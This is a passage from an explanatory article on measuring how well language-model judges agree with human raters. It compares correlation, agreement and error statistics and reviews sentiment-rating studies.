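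Lin's coefficient also equals r multiplied by a factor for offset and differences in spread. The factor is 2 ÷ (v + 1/v + u²), where v is the ratio of the two standard deviations and u is the difference between the means divided by the square root of the product of the standard deviations. For Judge A, v is 1 and u² is 0.5, so the factor is 0.8. For Judge B, v is 2 and u is 0, which also gives 0.8. Judge C has a factor of 1 and an r of 0.8. Reporting r and the factor separately would distinguish Judge C from Judges A and B, but not Judge A from Judge B.

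Krippendorff's alpha is another comparison of observed with expected disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

The expected disagreement comes from pooling all the scores, whoever gave them. For Judge A, the average squared gap is 1 within a text and 5 between any two of the ten pooled scores, so alpha is 0.80. Judges B and C both have 0.82. *Rating Roulette* (2025) prefers alpha to kappa because alpha can handle missing ratings and any number of raters, and because researchers can match the measure of disagreement to the scale. For example, they can use squared gaps for points on a scale or mismatches for labels.

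Comparing alpha with rho can suggest why judges disagree. If several judges used the scale differently but ranked the texts alike, alpha would be low and rho high. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public-sector uses of language models, checked for this pattern among three judge models and found that the two statistics were nearly identical. The judges therefore disagreed about how to rank the answers as well as how to use the scale.

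The intraclass correlation, or ICC, divides the variation in scores into differences between items, differences between raters' averages, and a remainder. It has two main forms:

consistency ICC = item variance ÷ (item variance + remainder)

absolute-agreement ICC = item variance ÷ (item variance + rater variance + remainder)

With one judge and one reference score, the consistency form equals Lin's formula without the term for the difference between the means. It gives 1 for Judge A, whose offset it ignores, and 0.8 for Judges B and C. The absolute-agreement form, with its usual correction for small samples, gives 0.83 for all three. Each form has one version for a single rater and another for the mean of several raters. Nagl and colleagues used absolute-agreement ICCs to measure the reliability of their human graders, individually and as a group. Readers need these reliabilities to work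 out the correlation ceiling.

An alpha between two runs of the same judge measures repeatability, and papers should not present it as agreement with people. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found judges whose repeated verdicts agreed with an alpha above 0.95, even though the order of the answers strongly influenced those verdicts.

### Errors in points

None of these coefficients gives the size of an error in points on the scale. Two simpler statistics do:

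signed bias = average of (judge's score − panel's score)

mean absolute error = average size of the gap, ignoring its sign

Signed bias is +1 for Judge A and 0 for the others, so it shows the offset but misses compression and wrong order, where the errors cancel out. Mean absolute error is 1, 0.6 and 0.8 for the three judges, so it detects all three faults but doesn't distinguish between them. Mean absolute error is never smaller than the size of the bias, and the two are equal only when no error goes in the opposite direction, as for Judge A.

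Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, compared two small models as judges of answer quality on a scale of 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B's scores had a correlation of r = 0.275 with the mean rating of nine people, and Qwen2.5-7B's had r = 0.340. The 95% confidence intervals overlapped heavily, so the correlations gave little reason to prefer either model. But LLaMA's scores were 23.0 points too high on average and Qwen's were 9.5 points too high, with mean absolute errors of 27.7 and 18.6. LLaMA was clearly worse for any purpose that depends on the scores themselves, although it gave identical scores in three runs for 97.3% of the answers.

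A higher correlation can occur with a larger mean absolute error. In *REGARD*, the judges' average correlated 0.85 with human ratings of valence but only 0.57 with ratings of arousal, meaning how excited or calm a text is. Yet the mean absolute error was larger for valence (0.167) than for arousal (0.111). Human ratings of arousal may have varied less, which would leave less room for large errors and also lower the correlation.

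Rounding sets a lower limit on mean absolute error. If a judge's scores matched the panel's means exactly before being rounded to whole numbers, they would still be off by about 0.25 points on average after rounding. Rounding may therefore explain part of the 0.37-point average error of Vaugrante and Hagendorff's sentiment judges, though some of them used finer scales.

If a researcher squares the gaps before averaging them, the result divides exactly into three parts:

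mean squared error = bias² + (difference in standard deviations)² + 2 × (product of standard deviations) × (1 − r)

Judge A's error of 1 comes entirely from the first part, Judge B's 0.5 from the second, and Judge C's 0.8 from the third. So judges with the same value of Lin's coefficient can have different squared errors. *The Many-to-Many Mapping Between the Concordance Correlation Coefficient and the Mean Square Error* (2019) covers the general case.

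| Statistic | Judge A (too high) | Judge B (compressed) | Judge C (wrong order) | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | Offset and compression |
| Spearman's rho | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | Any distortion that keeps the order |
| Kendall's tau | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | Any distortion that keeps the order |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | −0.19 | 0.09 | 0 | Size and direction of misses |
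| Weighted kappa, squared penalty | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Which fault is present |
| Lin's coefficient | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Which fault is present |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared gaps | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 | Which fault is present |
| ICC, consistency | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Offset |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | Which fault is present |
| Signed bias | +1 | 0 | 0 | Errors that cancel out |
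| Mean absolute error | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Direction of errors |

A reader can identify the fault from signed bias, the two standard deviations and r together, but not from any single number in the table. A paper can report all four in one line. Adding more correlation or agreement coefficients helps less. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) calculated r, kappa and alpha between several models and human raters, and found that they showed broadly similar patterns and gave little insight into why model and human ratings differed.

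### Bland and Altman's argument

Medical researchers had the same problem before language models existed. In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, Bland and Altman (1986) considered when a new instrument can replace an old one. Bland measured how fast 17 colleagues and relatives could breathe out, using a standard meter and a smaller version. Most readings were between 400 and 650 litres a minute. The correlation between the two meters was 0.94, but some pairs of readings differed by as much as 80 litres a minute.

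Bland and Altman explain that correlation measures the strength of a relationship, and two instruments can be closely related without agreeing. Calipers that close on a fold of skin measure two thicknesses of fat, so their readings would correlate perfectly with the single thickness but always be twice as large. Correlation also depends on how widely the people or texts in the sample vary, so restricting the range can lower it even when the instruments agree just as well. A significance test doesn't establish agreement, since it would be very surprising if two methods of measuring the same thing were unrelated. In a study that Bland and Altman cite, two types of meter had a correlation of 0.992, and connecting them so that both measured the same breath produced a "material improvement" to 0.996. Ordinary ideas of a high correlation don't apply to such comparisons if 0.992 can be materially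 improved.

Bland and Altman proposed plotting the difference between the two measurements against their mean. The average difference is the bias. If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them should fall within two standard deviations of the bias. Bland and Altman called the ends of this range the limits of agreement. For the two meters, the limits were about −80 and +76 litres a minute, too wide for clinical use.

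The plot shows a different pattern for each judge. Judge A's differences form a horizontal line at +1. Judge B's differences fall steadily from +1 for the most negative text to −1 for the most positive, a pattern Vallejos calls proportional bias. Judge C's differences jump between +1 and −1 with no trend.

Researchers should plot the differences between the model's and human scores against the mean of the two. Plotting them against either score alone creates a misleading trend, because that score is part of the difference. Even the plot against the mean can mislead if the human scores are noisy, because noise increases their spread and would make a perfect judge's scores look compressed beside a single rater's. Averaging ratings from a panel of ten removes most of this effect.

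The limits of agreement are estimates, each with a standard error of roughly √(3 × s² ÷ n), where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of texts. If s is 0.5 points and n is 100, the 95% confidence interval for each limit extends about 0.17 points either way.

The acceptable width of the limits of agreement depends on the study, and Bland and Altman advise deciding it in advance. Wide limits would be a serious problem for an app that flags individual messages. They matter less in a comparison of two groups of several thousand posts, because random errors largely average out. A small difference in bias between the groups can distort that comparison more than random errors do.

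### What "very strong" means

Papers often attach a verbal label to a correlation. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) call an r of 0.80 or more "very strong" in *Judge's Verdict* and use it as the first of two tests for a judge. Fifty-four models and three experts scored 1,994 answers for accuracy against a reference answer, and 36 of the models passed the first test.

Han and colleagues added a second test because a judge can be consistently too harsh and still have a perfect correlation. They averaged the judge's kappa with each of the three experts and compared it with the average kappa between experts, which was 0.801. They then divided the difference by the standard deviation of the experts' kappas to get a z-score. They classed 23 judges with a z between −1 and 1 as human-like and four with a higher z as "super-consistent", while the other nine failed. Each kappa compares two individual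 raters, so the judge does not benefit from being compared with averaged ratings.

The paper justifies the second test with a hypothetical judge that scores 0.3 too low on a scale of 0 to 1. This judge has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. The reasoning is sound, but no real judge in the study behaved like this. Every model with an r of at least 0.80 had a kappa of at least 0.709. The nine that failed the second test had kappas of up to 0.754, while the lowest kappa among those that passed was 0.753. The second test therefore mostly separated judges that were similar to each other. Its cutoff is also uncertain, because it relies on a standard deviation estimated from only three experts' kappas.

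The label itself has a weak basis. Han and colleagues cite *User's guide to correlation coefficients* (Akoglu, 2018), which lists three published schemes. An r of 0.7 is "strong" in the psychology scheme, "very strong" in the political science scheme and "moderate" in the medical scheme. For Lin's coefficient, values above 0.8 are "excellent" in one scheme and anything below 0.90 is "poor" in another. Akoglu concludes that there are no absolute rules and warns against overinterpretation.

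These schemes also cover relationships between different things, such as a person's age and blood pressure, where 0.8 would be remarkable, but a judge and a panel are supposed to measure the same thing. Even after the best possible correction for offset and compression, the remaining errors have a standard deviation of √(1 − r²) times the panel's. If the panel's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.9 points when r is 0.8 and still 0.36 points when r is 0.97.

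### When correlation is enough

Some studies need only the order of the scores, or their relationship to another variable. If a researcher correlated the sentiment of reviews with sales, Judge A's and Judge B's scores would give the same result as the panel's, because adding a constant to every score or halving every distance from the mean doesn't change a correlation. But a regression predicting Judge B's scores from sales would have half the slope of one predicting the panel's scores.

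Ranking systems is another such use, and it was the reason Nagl and colleagues reported rank correlations. In *REGARD*, two judges gave noticeably different arousal scores to the same texts, but ranked the 19 models by average arousal in nearly the same order, with a rho of 0.93. The study grouped models by their relative positions, so the difference in absolute scores mattered little. But the two judges might share an error, and the modest correlation with human ratings of arousal does not rule this out. An offset is also harmless to a ranking only if it is about the same for every system. A judge that adds a point to the scores for one model's texts but not another's can reverse their order.

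A judge may therefore be adequate for one decision and inadequate for another. A trader who buys the ten shares with the most positive headlines each day could use Judge A without correction. If the trader instead bought every share whose headline scored above 5, Judge A's extra point would lead to purchases of shares whose headlines the panel had rated 5 or lower.

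## How the choice of texts and averaging changes a correlation

A judge's correlation with human raters depends on the texts in the test as well as on the judge. The same judge, making errors of the same size, can have an r of 0.98 on one set of texts and 0.45 on another. The correlation also changes if the researcher pools texts from different groups or compares averages instead of single scores.

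### Range restriction

Suppose a judge's score for each text is the true sentiment plus a random error. Let σ be the standard deviation of true sentiment across the texts, and σ_e the standard deviation of the errors. As with the correlation ceiling, the covariance between the judge's scores and true sentiment is just the variance of true sentiment, σ². The variance of the judge's scores is σ² + σ_e², so:

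r = σ² ÷ (σ × √(σ² + σ_e²)) = σ ÷ √(σ² + σ_e²)

Only σ_e depends on the judge. The other quantity, σ, depends on which texts the researcher chose.

The correlation (r) between a judge's scores and true sentiment falls when the texts vary less in sentiment, even if the judge's errors stay the same size. This is called range restriction. Suppose a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, so about four in five scores are within half a point of the truth. If the texts range from furious to ecstatic, true sentiment might have a standard deviation of 1.8, and r would be 1.8 ÷ √(3.24 + 0.16), or 0.98. On milder texts with a standard deviation of 0.4, r would be 0.71, and with 0.2 it would be 0.45.

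| Standard deviation of true sentiment | r with true sentiment | Pairs of texts in the right order | r with the mean of ten raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.98 | 93% | 0.97 |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | 75% | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 65% | 0.29 |

The third column gives the share of pairs in the right order, which is ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π under the assumption of normal distributions. Guessing would give 50%. The last column includes the effect of noise in the panel's mean with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, which is what ten raters would produce if single ratings had a reliability of 0.86 on the widest set of texts. Range restriction therefore also lowers the correlation ceiling, from 0.99 in the first row to 0.66 in the last.

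This matters when a study's own texts are less extreme than the ones in the validation test. A company might want to know which of two chatbots writes warmer replies to customers. Nearly all the replies are polite, and people would rate most of them between 4.5 and 5.5. A test on texts from furious to rapturous mainly checks whether the judge can tell those extremes apart, but the company needs a judge that can tell civil replies from friendly ones. A judge with an r of 0.97 in its validation paper might put a third of such pairs in the wrong order.

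A reader can make a rough conversion if the paper reports the standard deviation of its reference scores. Rearranging the formula gives σ_e = σ × √(1/r² − 1). An r of 0.97 on texts with a standard deviation of 1.8 implies errors of about 0.45 points, which would give an r of about 0.66 on texts with a standard deviation of 0.4. The conversion assumes that all the noise comes from the judge and that its errors are as large on mild texts as on extreme ones. A judge that compresses its scores towards the middle would make its largest errors at the extremes, so the estimated r for mild texts would be too low.

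*REGARD* had this kind of mismatch. Its judges' correlation of 0.85 with human ratings of valence came from a study whose subjects ranged from wars and earthquakes to monuments and holidays. But the 19 models it compared differed much less, with average valences from 0.61 to 0.76 on a scale of 0 to 1. The judges' mean absolute error of 0.167 was larger than that range. The comparison between models may still be sound, because each average covers up to 500 responses. But the correlation of 0.85 is weak evidence for it, since a judge could achieve much of that correlation by rating holidays higher than earthquakes.

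Correlations can differ sharply even within one paper. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compared a judge's scores with the mean rating of three people on three creative tasks. Spearman's rho was 0.575 for image generation, 0.171 for outreach and 0.156 for inventing acronyms. These ratings did not measure sentiment. The low figures may reflect submissions of similar quality, but they may also reflect harder tasks or noisier raters. The average of the three correlations, 0.301, isn't close to any of them.

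### Pooling different groups

Pooling can raise a correlation without any improvement in the judge. Here are invented scores for four complaints and four thank-you notes:

| | Panel's scores | Judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 1, 2 |
| Thank-you notes | 6, 6, 7, 7 | 6, 7, 6, 7 |

The judge's scores don't correlate with the panel's among the complaints (r is 0) or among the thank-you notes (r is also 0). For all eight texts together, the covariance is 6.25 and both variances are 6.5, so r is 0.96. The judge's scores only separate complaints from thank-you notes, so they would be no use for studying whether complaints became angrier after a price rise.

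Combining different kinds of text can also lower a correlation. Suppose the panel scores three formal emails 2, 3 and 4, and three slangy posts 4, 5 and 6. A judge that scores formal writing as warmer gives the emails 4, 5 and 6 and the posts 2, 3 and 4. Within each group r is 1, but over all six texts it is −0.2. This judge would be fine for tracking the tone of emails over time, but it would reverse a comparison between emails and posts.

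The overall covariance is the covariance between the groups' averages plus the average covariance within groups. Landesberg (2026) used this split in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* to examine how well GPT-5 rated chatbot answers. The data covered 5,000 prompts with four answers each, and the reference was a quality score released with the answers, not a sentiment rating. The overall r was 0.47, but subtracting each prompt's average from its scores lowered it to 0.27.

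Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Within-prompt agreement therefore contributed √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27, or about 0.06, to the overall r. The other 0.41 came from agreement about which prompts had better answers on average, which was little help in choosing among the four answers to one prompt. The judge's top choice was the best answer 32% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick, and choosing by its scores achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought.

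Tied scores explain part of this weakness. GPT-5 could use any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of them, and it gave both answers the same score in about two-thirds of pairs. Landesberg also had it compare answers directly, in an easier test with two answers per prompt, some of them deliberately bad. Compared with separate scoring of the same pairs, this reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement captured from 21% to 61%. So the model could often detect differences that its separate scores didn't show.

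When a sentiment study gives several models the same prompts, answers to a question about bereavement will be sombre and answers about holidays cheerful, whichever model writes them. Agreement between the judge and human raters on that difference raises the overall r. Landesberg accepts that the overall figure can suit a comparison of models across many prompts. But if every model answers every prompt, the differences between prompts cancel out, and the accuracy of the comparison depends on how well the judge's scores follow the differences between answers to the same prompt, averaged over many prompts.

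### Averaging before comparing

Researchers can also average the scores first and then correlate the averages, which usually gives a higher figure. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, reported correlations with and without averaging. Twenty-five models each answered 20 prompts five times, which produced 2,500 responses. Three language models rated the responses on five traits, such as how guarded or verbose they were, and no judge rated a model from its own developer. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the responses.

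On single responses, the correlation between the judges and the human raters ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. When Contreras averaged the scores for each model and correlated the 25 pairs of averages, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.78. These figures do not apply to sentiment, because the traits are different and people probably find "deferential" harder to rate than "positive". Contreras also chose the 300 responses to include low, middling and high scores from the judges, which widened the range of scores and, as Contreras points out, probably raised the correlations.

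The correlations between models fell to between 0.25 and 0.63 when the judges' averages covered all 2,500 responses instead. The wider range is one possible reason for the gap. Another is that averages over the same 300 responses share whatever was unusual about those responses. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only 25 models. The 95% interval for the 0.63 correlation ran from 0.18 to 0.84.

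Averaging raises the correlation because it shrinks the judge's random errors, and the formula for range restriction can be used to calculate the effect. If a researcher averages m scores per model, the random errors in the average have a standard deviation of σ_e ÷ √m. Suppose the models' true average sentiment has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the judge's errors on single texts have a standard deviation of 0.4, as before. Averaging 25 texts per model cuts the standard deviation of the errors to 0.08, so r is 0.2 ÷ √(0.04 + 0.0064), or 0.93, compared with 0.45 on single texts whose true sentiment has the same spread.

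Averaging removes only errors that differ from text to text. The judge might also misread each model's style, scoring everything from one model a little high and everything from another a little low. If these errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, r falls from 0.93 to 0.68, and no number of texts can raise it above 0.71. In Contreras's study, the judges' average verbosity ratings correlated 0.87 with the number of words a model wrote, while the human averages correlated only 0.44. A similar error may explain this difference. If so, more responses from each model would not have brought the judges' verbosity ratings closer to the human ones.

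Averaging several judges has the same limit. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges on tasks with known answers. The nine are therefore equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Rewording the prompt barely changed this number, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), GPT-5's ratings correlated with the average human rating about as well as the mean of two randomly chosen people did. Averaging more people raised the correlation substantially, but averaging repeated runs of GPT-5 raised it only a little, probably because repeated runs share most of their errors and different people do not.

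Agreement can therefore be high on averages and poor on single texts. The two judges in *REGARD* ranked the 19 models almost identically, but their scores for the arousal of individual responses had a correlation of only 0.46. A correlation between averages is the right evidence for a study that compares the same kind of averages, such as a steering experiment that averages scores at each dose of an intervention on a model. It can't justify using the judge to pick out individual angry customers.

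### Splitting texts by how far people agree

Texts can also be divided by how much the human raters agreed on them. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues divided several datasets this way in *Beyond correlation* (2024). In one dataset, five people had labelled each of about 10,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The judge was Claude 3 Sonnet, and its label for each pair was the most common of 20 answers.

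| Agreement among the five people | Share of pairs | Alpha between people | Alpha between judge and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer than four agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Over all the pairs, the judge appears to agree with people slightly better than they agree with each other, but only because of the pairs on which people disagreed. Elangovan and colleagues showed how misleading this can be by simulating two human raters and a third that chose labels at random. When the two humans disagree on a text, their agreement is zero, but a random label may still match one of them. Random labels can therefore seem as good as human ones if the set has enough such texts.

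The table also exaggerates the judge's shortfall on the clear pairs. Alpha between people is 1.00 there only because the researchers selected pairs on which all five people agreed, and a sixth would surely have disagreed with some of those labels. In the other rows, the judge has the usual advantage of being compared with a majority. The judge's own results on the clear pairs are more informative. It matched the unanimous label on 89% of them, and on 80% in a similar dataset. Doubtful human labels are unlikely to explain the remaining errors.

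Elangovan and colleagues also had Mistral Large 2 rate the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. All three experts gave the same rating to 12% of the summaries. Alpha between judge and experts was 0.49 for all summaries and 0.35 for this subset, while Spearman's rho rose from 0.56 to 0.62. This is probably because the experts agreed most at the ends of the scale, while the judge never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, which lowers alpha but not rho.

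Sentiment raters probably also agree most about extreme texts. If so, the clear texts will include most of the strongly negative and strongly positive ones, while the contested texts will cluster near neutral. The clear texts will then have a higher r partly because their scores cover a wider range. A paper that reports r for each subset should also give the standard deviation of each subset's reference scores, so that readers can tell how much of the difference comes from range.

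### Texts whose human ratings were already public

A judge may also agree with people because its training data included their ratings. Psychologists publish word norms, which are tables of average human ratings for thousands of words. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) compared models with people using the Glasgow norms, which give the valence of 5,553 English words. *Machine individuality* (2026) used a list with valence scores for 19,971 terms. Both lists were public years before companies trained the current models. Standard review datasets pose the same risk because the star rating usually appears beside the text.

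If a judge has memorized published ratings, a researcher can overestimate how well it rates new words. Suppose its r is 0.80 on words whose ratings were not in its training data. If it had memorized the exact published ratings for half the words in a test, the average variance of its errors would halve and r would rise to 0.88.

Evidence that this happens with sentiment is indirect. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found experimental evidence that models had memorized published psychological questionnaires. The signs were stronger for widely used questionnaires and for larger models within a family. A questionnaire is a short text that many websites reproduce, so a model could learn it more easily than a table of 20,000 numbers. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, treat inflated agreement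 on word norms as a risk to guard against but do not estimate its size. They report that training a model further on 2,000 human ratings of the age at which people learn English words barely improved its estimates, perhaps because the model already knew English well or had already seen the ratings.

Conde and colleagues recommend several checks. Researchers can search a fully open model's training data for the ratings. For other models, they can use ratings published after the stated training cutoff, although outsiders can't verify that date. They can also use methods that detect whether a model has seen a particular text, but these can miss cases. The most reliable solution is to collect new ratings themselves, preferably for new words or texts.

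Vaugrante and Hagendorff did this for sentiment, using new sentences and new human ratings that no judge could have recalled. The average alpha was still about 0.96, and it was almost identical with or without scored example sentences in the prompt. Judges can therefore reach high agreement on sentiment without remembering published ratings. But the sentences were deliberately varied in sentiment, so the result is weak evidence about agreement on mild texts.

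To estimate the effect of memory, a researcher could give one judge both old and new texts. Comparing the two correlations could mislead, because a narrower range in the new texts could also lower their correlation. The size of the errors in points is a better guide. If the judge is off by 0.2 points on old texts and 0.4 on new ones of the same kind and spread, memory is a plausible explanation. New texts also stop being new once models are trained on them. Vaugrante and Hagendorff have put their sentences and ratings online, where developers may collect them to train later models.

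## How closely language models match human raters on sentiment

*GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis* (Rathje, Mirea and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first large tests of language models as sentiment judges. The researchers compared three OpenAI models with human raters on 15 datasets, which held 47,925 texts in 12 languages. Several of the datasets had been online for years, and the models might have memorized their ratings, so the researchers also obtained 213 news headlines whose ratings were available only on request.

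People had rated the headlines from 1 to 7 for sentiment and four emotions. The newest model, GPT-4 Turbo, had correlations of 0.59 to 0.77 with the human ratings on these five qualities, while word lists had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.30. These results are a strong reason to replace word lists but a weaker reason to replace human raters, because even a correlation of 0.77 leaves errors about 64% as large as the spread of the human ratings. Some of that error is noise in the ratings themselves.

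Results for labels were more mixed. On English tweets that people had labelled positive, negative or neutral, GPT-3.5 Turbo had an F1 score of 0.685, barely above the 0.677 of the best system in a 2017 competition. The newer GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo scored lower, at 0.633 and 0.615, and the three models ranked in the same order in Arabic. GPT-4 more often labelled neutral tweets positive or negative. In seven of eight African languages, classifiers trained on labelled tweets beat the best GPT model. In Igbo, the classifier scored 0.83 and the GPT model 0.62.

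### 120 judge designs and 501 sentences

Vaugrante and Hagendorff built their 120 judge designs with ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each human rater saw 50 sentences in random order, and the researchers excluded raters who failed the attention checks or finished too quickly. They set aside 99 of the original 600 sentences as examples for the longer prompts, favoring sentences on which the raters agreed. The 501 left for the test were therefore probably slightly harder than the full set.

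The judges had an alpha of about 0.96, an average error of 0.37 points, and very little bias. Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged the absolute value of each design's bias and got 0.07 points on the seven-point scale. Only one design, Qwen 3.8 27B with the 1–7 scale and the medium-length prompt, was biased by more than 0.2 points, and its bias was 0.23.

An average error of 0.37 points is small by human standards. If true sentiment had a standard deviation of 1.8 points across the sentences, and alpha between raters was 0.86, an additional person would miss the ten raters' mean by about 0.6 points. Even a perfect judge would miss it by about 0.18 points, because the mean contains some noise.

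Across sentiment and toxicity, 67% of the designs still had a statistically significant bias relative to the human ratings, because a sample of 500 sentences is large enough to detect a shift of less than a tenth of a point. For sentiment, 16% of designs had a medium or large effect by the paper's measure of effect size. That measure depends on how consistently the errors go in one direction, so a judge that rated nearly every sentence 0.1 points too high would count as having a large effect.

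Vaugrante and Hagendorff also changed one part of the design at a time and recorded how far the results moved, in points on the 1–7 scale:

| Part changed | Average change in bias | Largest change in bias | Average change in mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Scale | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Model | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.05 |

The amount of detail in the prompt barely mattered. Alpha was 0.963 or 0.964 whether the prompt was a single instruction or a long guide with examples. Errors were smaller on the finer scales (0.32 points for 0–1 and 0.33 for 0–100) than on the coarser ones (0.41 for 1–7 and 0.42 for −3 to 3). Rounding probably explains most of the difference, since rounding scores to whole numbers would raise a judge's average error from 0.32 points to about 0.39.

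The choice of model had the largest effect on bias and mostly determined whether a judge rated too high or too low. Vaugrante and Hagendorff report that the direction of bias reversed in 83% of pairs of designs that differed only in the model. This can't be literally right, because with ten models, at most 25 of the 45 pairs can have opposite biases. The 83% is probably the share of prompt and scale combinations (10 of 12) in which some models rated too high and others too low.

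No model was consistently the best. Five models ranked first in at least one of the 12 combinations, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was in the top three on the seven-point scales but between eighth and tenth on the 0–100 scale. The differences in alpha were so small that these changes in rank hardly matter for someone choosing a judge, though they matter more when a paper names the best of several models after testing them with only one prompt and one scale.

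Averaging three judges that used different models reduced mean absolute bias by 28% when Vaugrante and Hagendorff kept the prompt and scale fixed, and by 37% when they varied those too. A single judge was off by only 0.07 points, so even the larger reduction was less than 0.03 points. Most of the gain came from adding a second judge.

These reductions apply to a judge's average over all the sentences, and errors on individual sentences may be harder to remove. The judge designs had an average alpha of 0.97 with each other, slightly higher than their alpha with people. After correction for noise in the panel's mean, each judge correlated about 0.97 with true sentiment. If two judges agreed only because both tracked true sentiment, their correlation with each other would be about 0.94 (0.97 × 0.97). They therefore seem to share some errors, which averaging their scores can't remove.

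The two older tools, VADER and TextBlob, had smaller biases than the language models, at 0.05 and 0.02 points, although their scores for individual sentences were off by more than a point on average. A program that returned 4 for every sentence would also have no bias on a set that averaged 4, because its errors on positive and negative sentences would cancel out. VADER's and TextBlob's errors may cancel for a similar reason. If so, their average scores would be much less accurate on a set of mostly positive reviews.

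The same ten models did worse on toxicity. Their average error was 0.61 points and their mean absolute bias was 0.16, and changing only the scale could move the bias by up to 0.93 points. Most of the problem came from the −3 to 3 scale, on which the models rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the models treat zero as "neutral", although it means moderately toxic on this scale. Sentiment does have a neutral midpoint, so the scale caused no comparable problem there.

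A third task shows why overall agreement can be misleading. The models judged whether each of 600 answers to difficult exam questions was correct, and every design was right at least 92.7% of the time. The shortest and longest prompts were almost equally accurate, but 81% of the mistakes with the shortest prompt were wrong answers accepted as correct, compared with 52% with the longest.

The sentiment result is strong evidence about short, self-contained sentences that a language model wrote to cover the scale. These sentences probably express sentiment clearly, because the model was asked to produce a particular level of it and the sentences don't depend on earlier messages. Texts that people write for their own purposes are a harder test.

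### Film reviews

Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, compared five inexpensive 2026 models with human raters on 5,000 short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. Twenty people rated each review on a scale of −4 to 4. For sentiment, Spearman's rho between model and human ratings ranged from 0.87 to 0.95. The human ratings have been public since 2014, so memorization may have raised the correlations.

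Jo and colleagues mainly tested whether the rating scale changes the result. Their 16 scales varied in the number of points (3 to 21), in whether they used whole numbers or decimals, and in whether they included negative values. Changing one of these features moved a text's score by about a tenth of the scale's length, or 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. It also moved about 20% of texts into a different third of the scale, for instance from neutral to positive. These figures are averages over sentiment, political leaning and toxicity, and toxicity scores were the most sensitive to the changes.

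This figure measures something different from the change of 0.06 points that Vaugrante and Hagendorff found, which helps explain why it looks much worse. Theirs is the change in a judge's average rating over all the sentences, so upward and downward moves cancel out. Jo and colleagues counted every move in either direction. They also included three-point scales, where a mildly positive review has to be rated either neutral or fully positive. Researchers can mostly ignore the choice of scale when comparing average sentiment, but not when counting positive reviews.

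In *Why do Large Language Models Judge Differently than Humans?*, Messerschmidt, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on 150,030 extracts from film reviews. At least three crowdworkers had rated each extract, and the researchers converted the average rating to a score between 0 and 1. They counted scores up to 0.4 as negative, scores above 0.6 as positive and the rest as neutral. GPT-4o chose directly among the three labels. The table shows how it labelled the extracts in each human category.

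| Human label | GPT-4o: negative | GPT-4o: neutral | GPT-4o: positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 82.6% | 16.8% | 0.5% |
| Neutral | 25.1% | 68.0% | 6.9% |
| Positive | 5.0% | 31.3% | 63.6% |

GPT-4o and the crowdworkers gave the same label to 71% of the extracts, with a kappa of 0.56. They gave opposite labels, one positive and the other negative, to only 2,735 extracts (1.8%). In 92% of these cases, the crowdworkers chose positive and GPT-4o chose negative. GPT-4o also labeled as neutral nearly a third of the extracts that the crowdworkers had labeled positive.

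Human raters labelled 33% of the extracts positive and 29% negative, while GPT-4o labelled 24% positive and 35% negative. A study using GPT-4o's labels would therefore find the reviews unfavourable on balance, whereas one using the human labels would find them favourable.

Part of this gap may come from the cut-offs. An extract with a human average of 0.62 counts as positive, but it is only just past the cut-off, which GPT-4o was not given. Many of the extracts are also fragments, such as "Like life on an island", that don't make clear whether the reviewer liked the film. About 40% of them had fewer than 40 characters.

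The human labels weren't always better. Messerschmidt and colleagues judged 457 of the contradictory cases themselves and agreed with GPT-4o in 44% of them and with the crowdworkers in 56%. They agreed with GPT-4o on 71% of the extracts it had called positive, but on only 18% of those it had called negative. This difference is partly due to how they chose the cases. They included every extract that people had rated negative, even the borderline ones, but included positive extracts only if people had rated them at least 0.8.

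### Comments, tweets and lyrics

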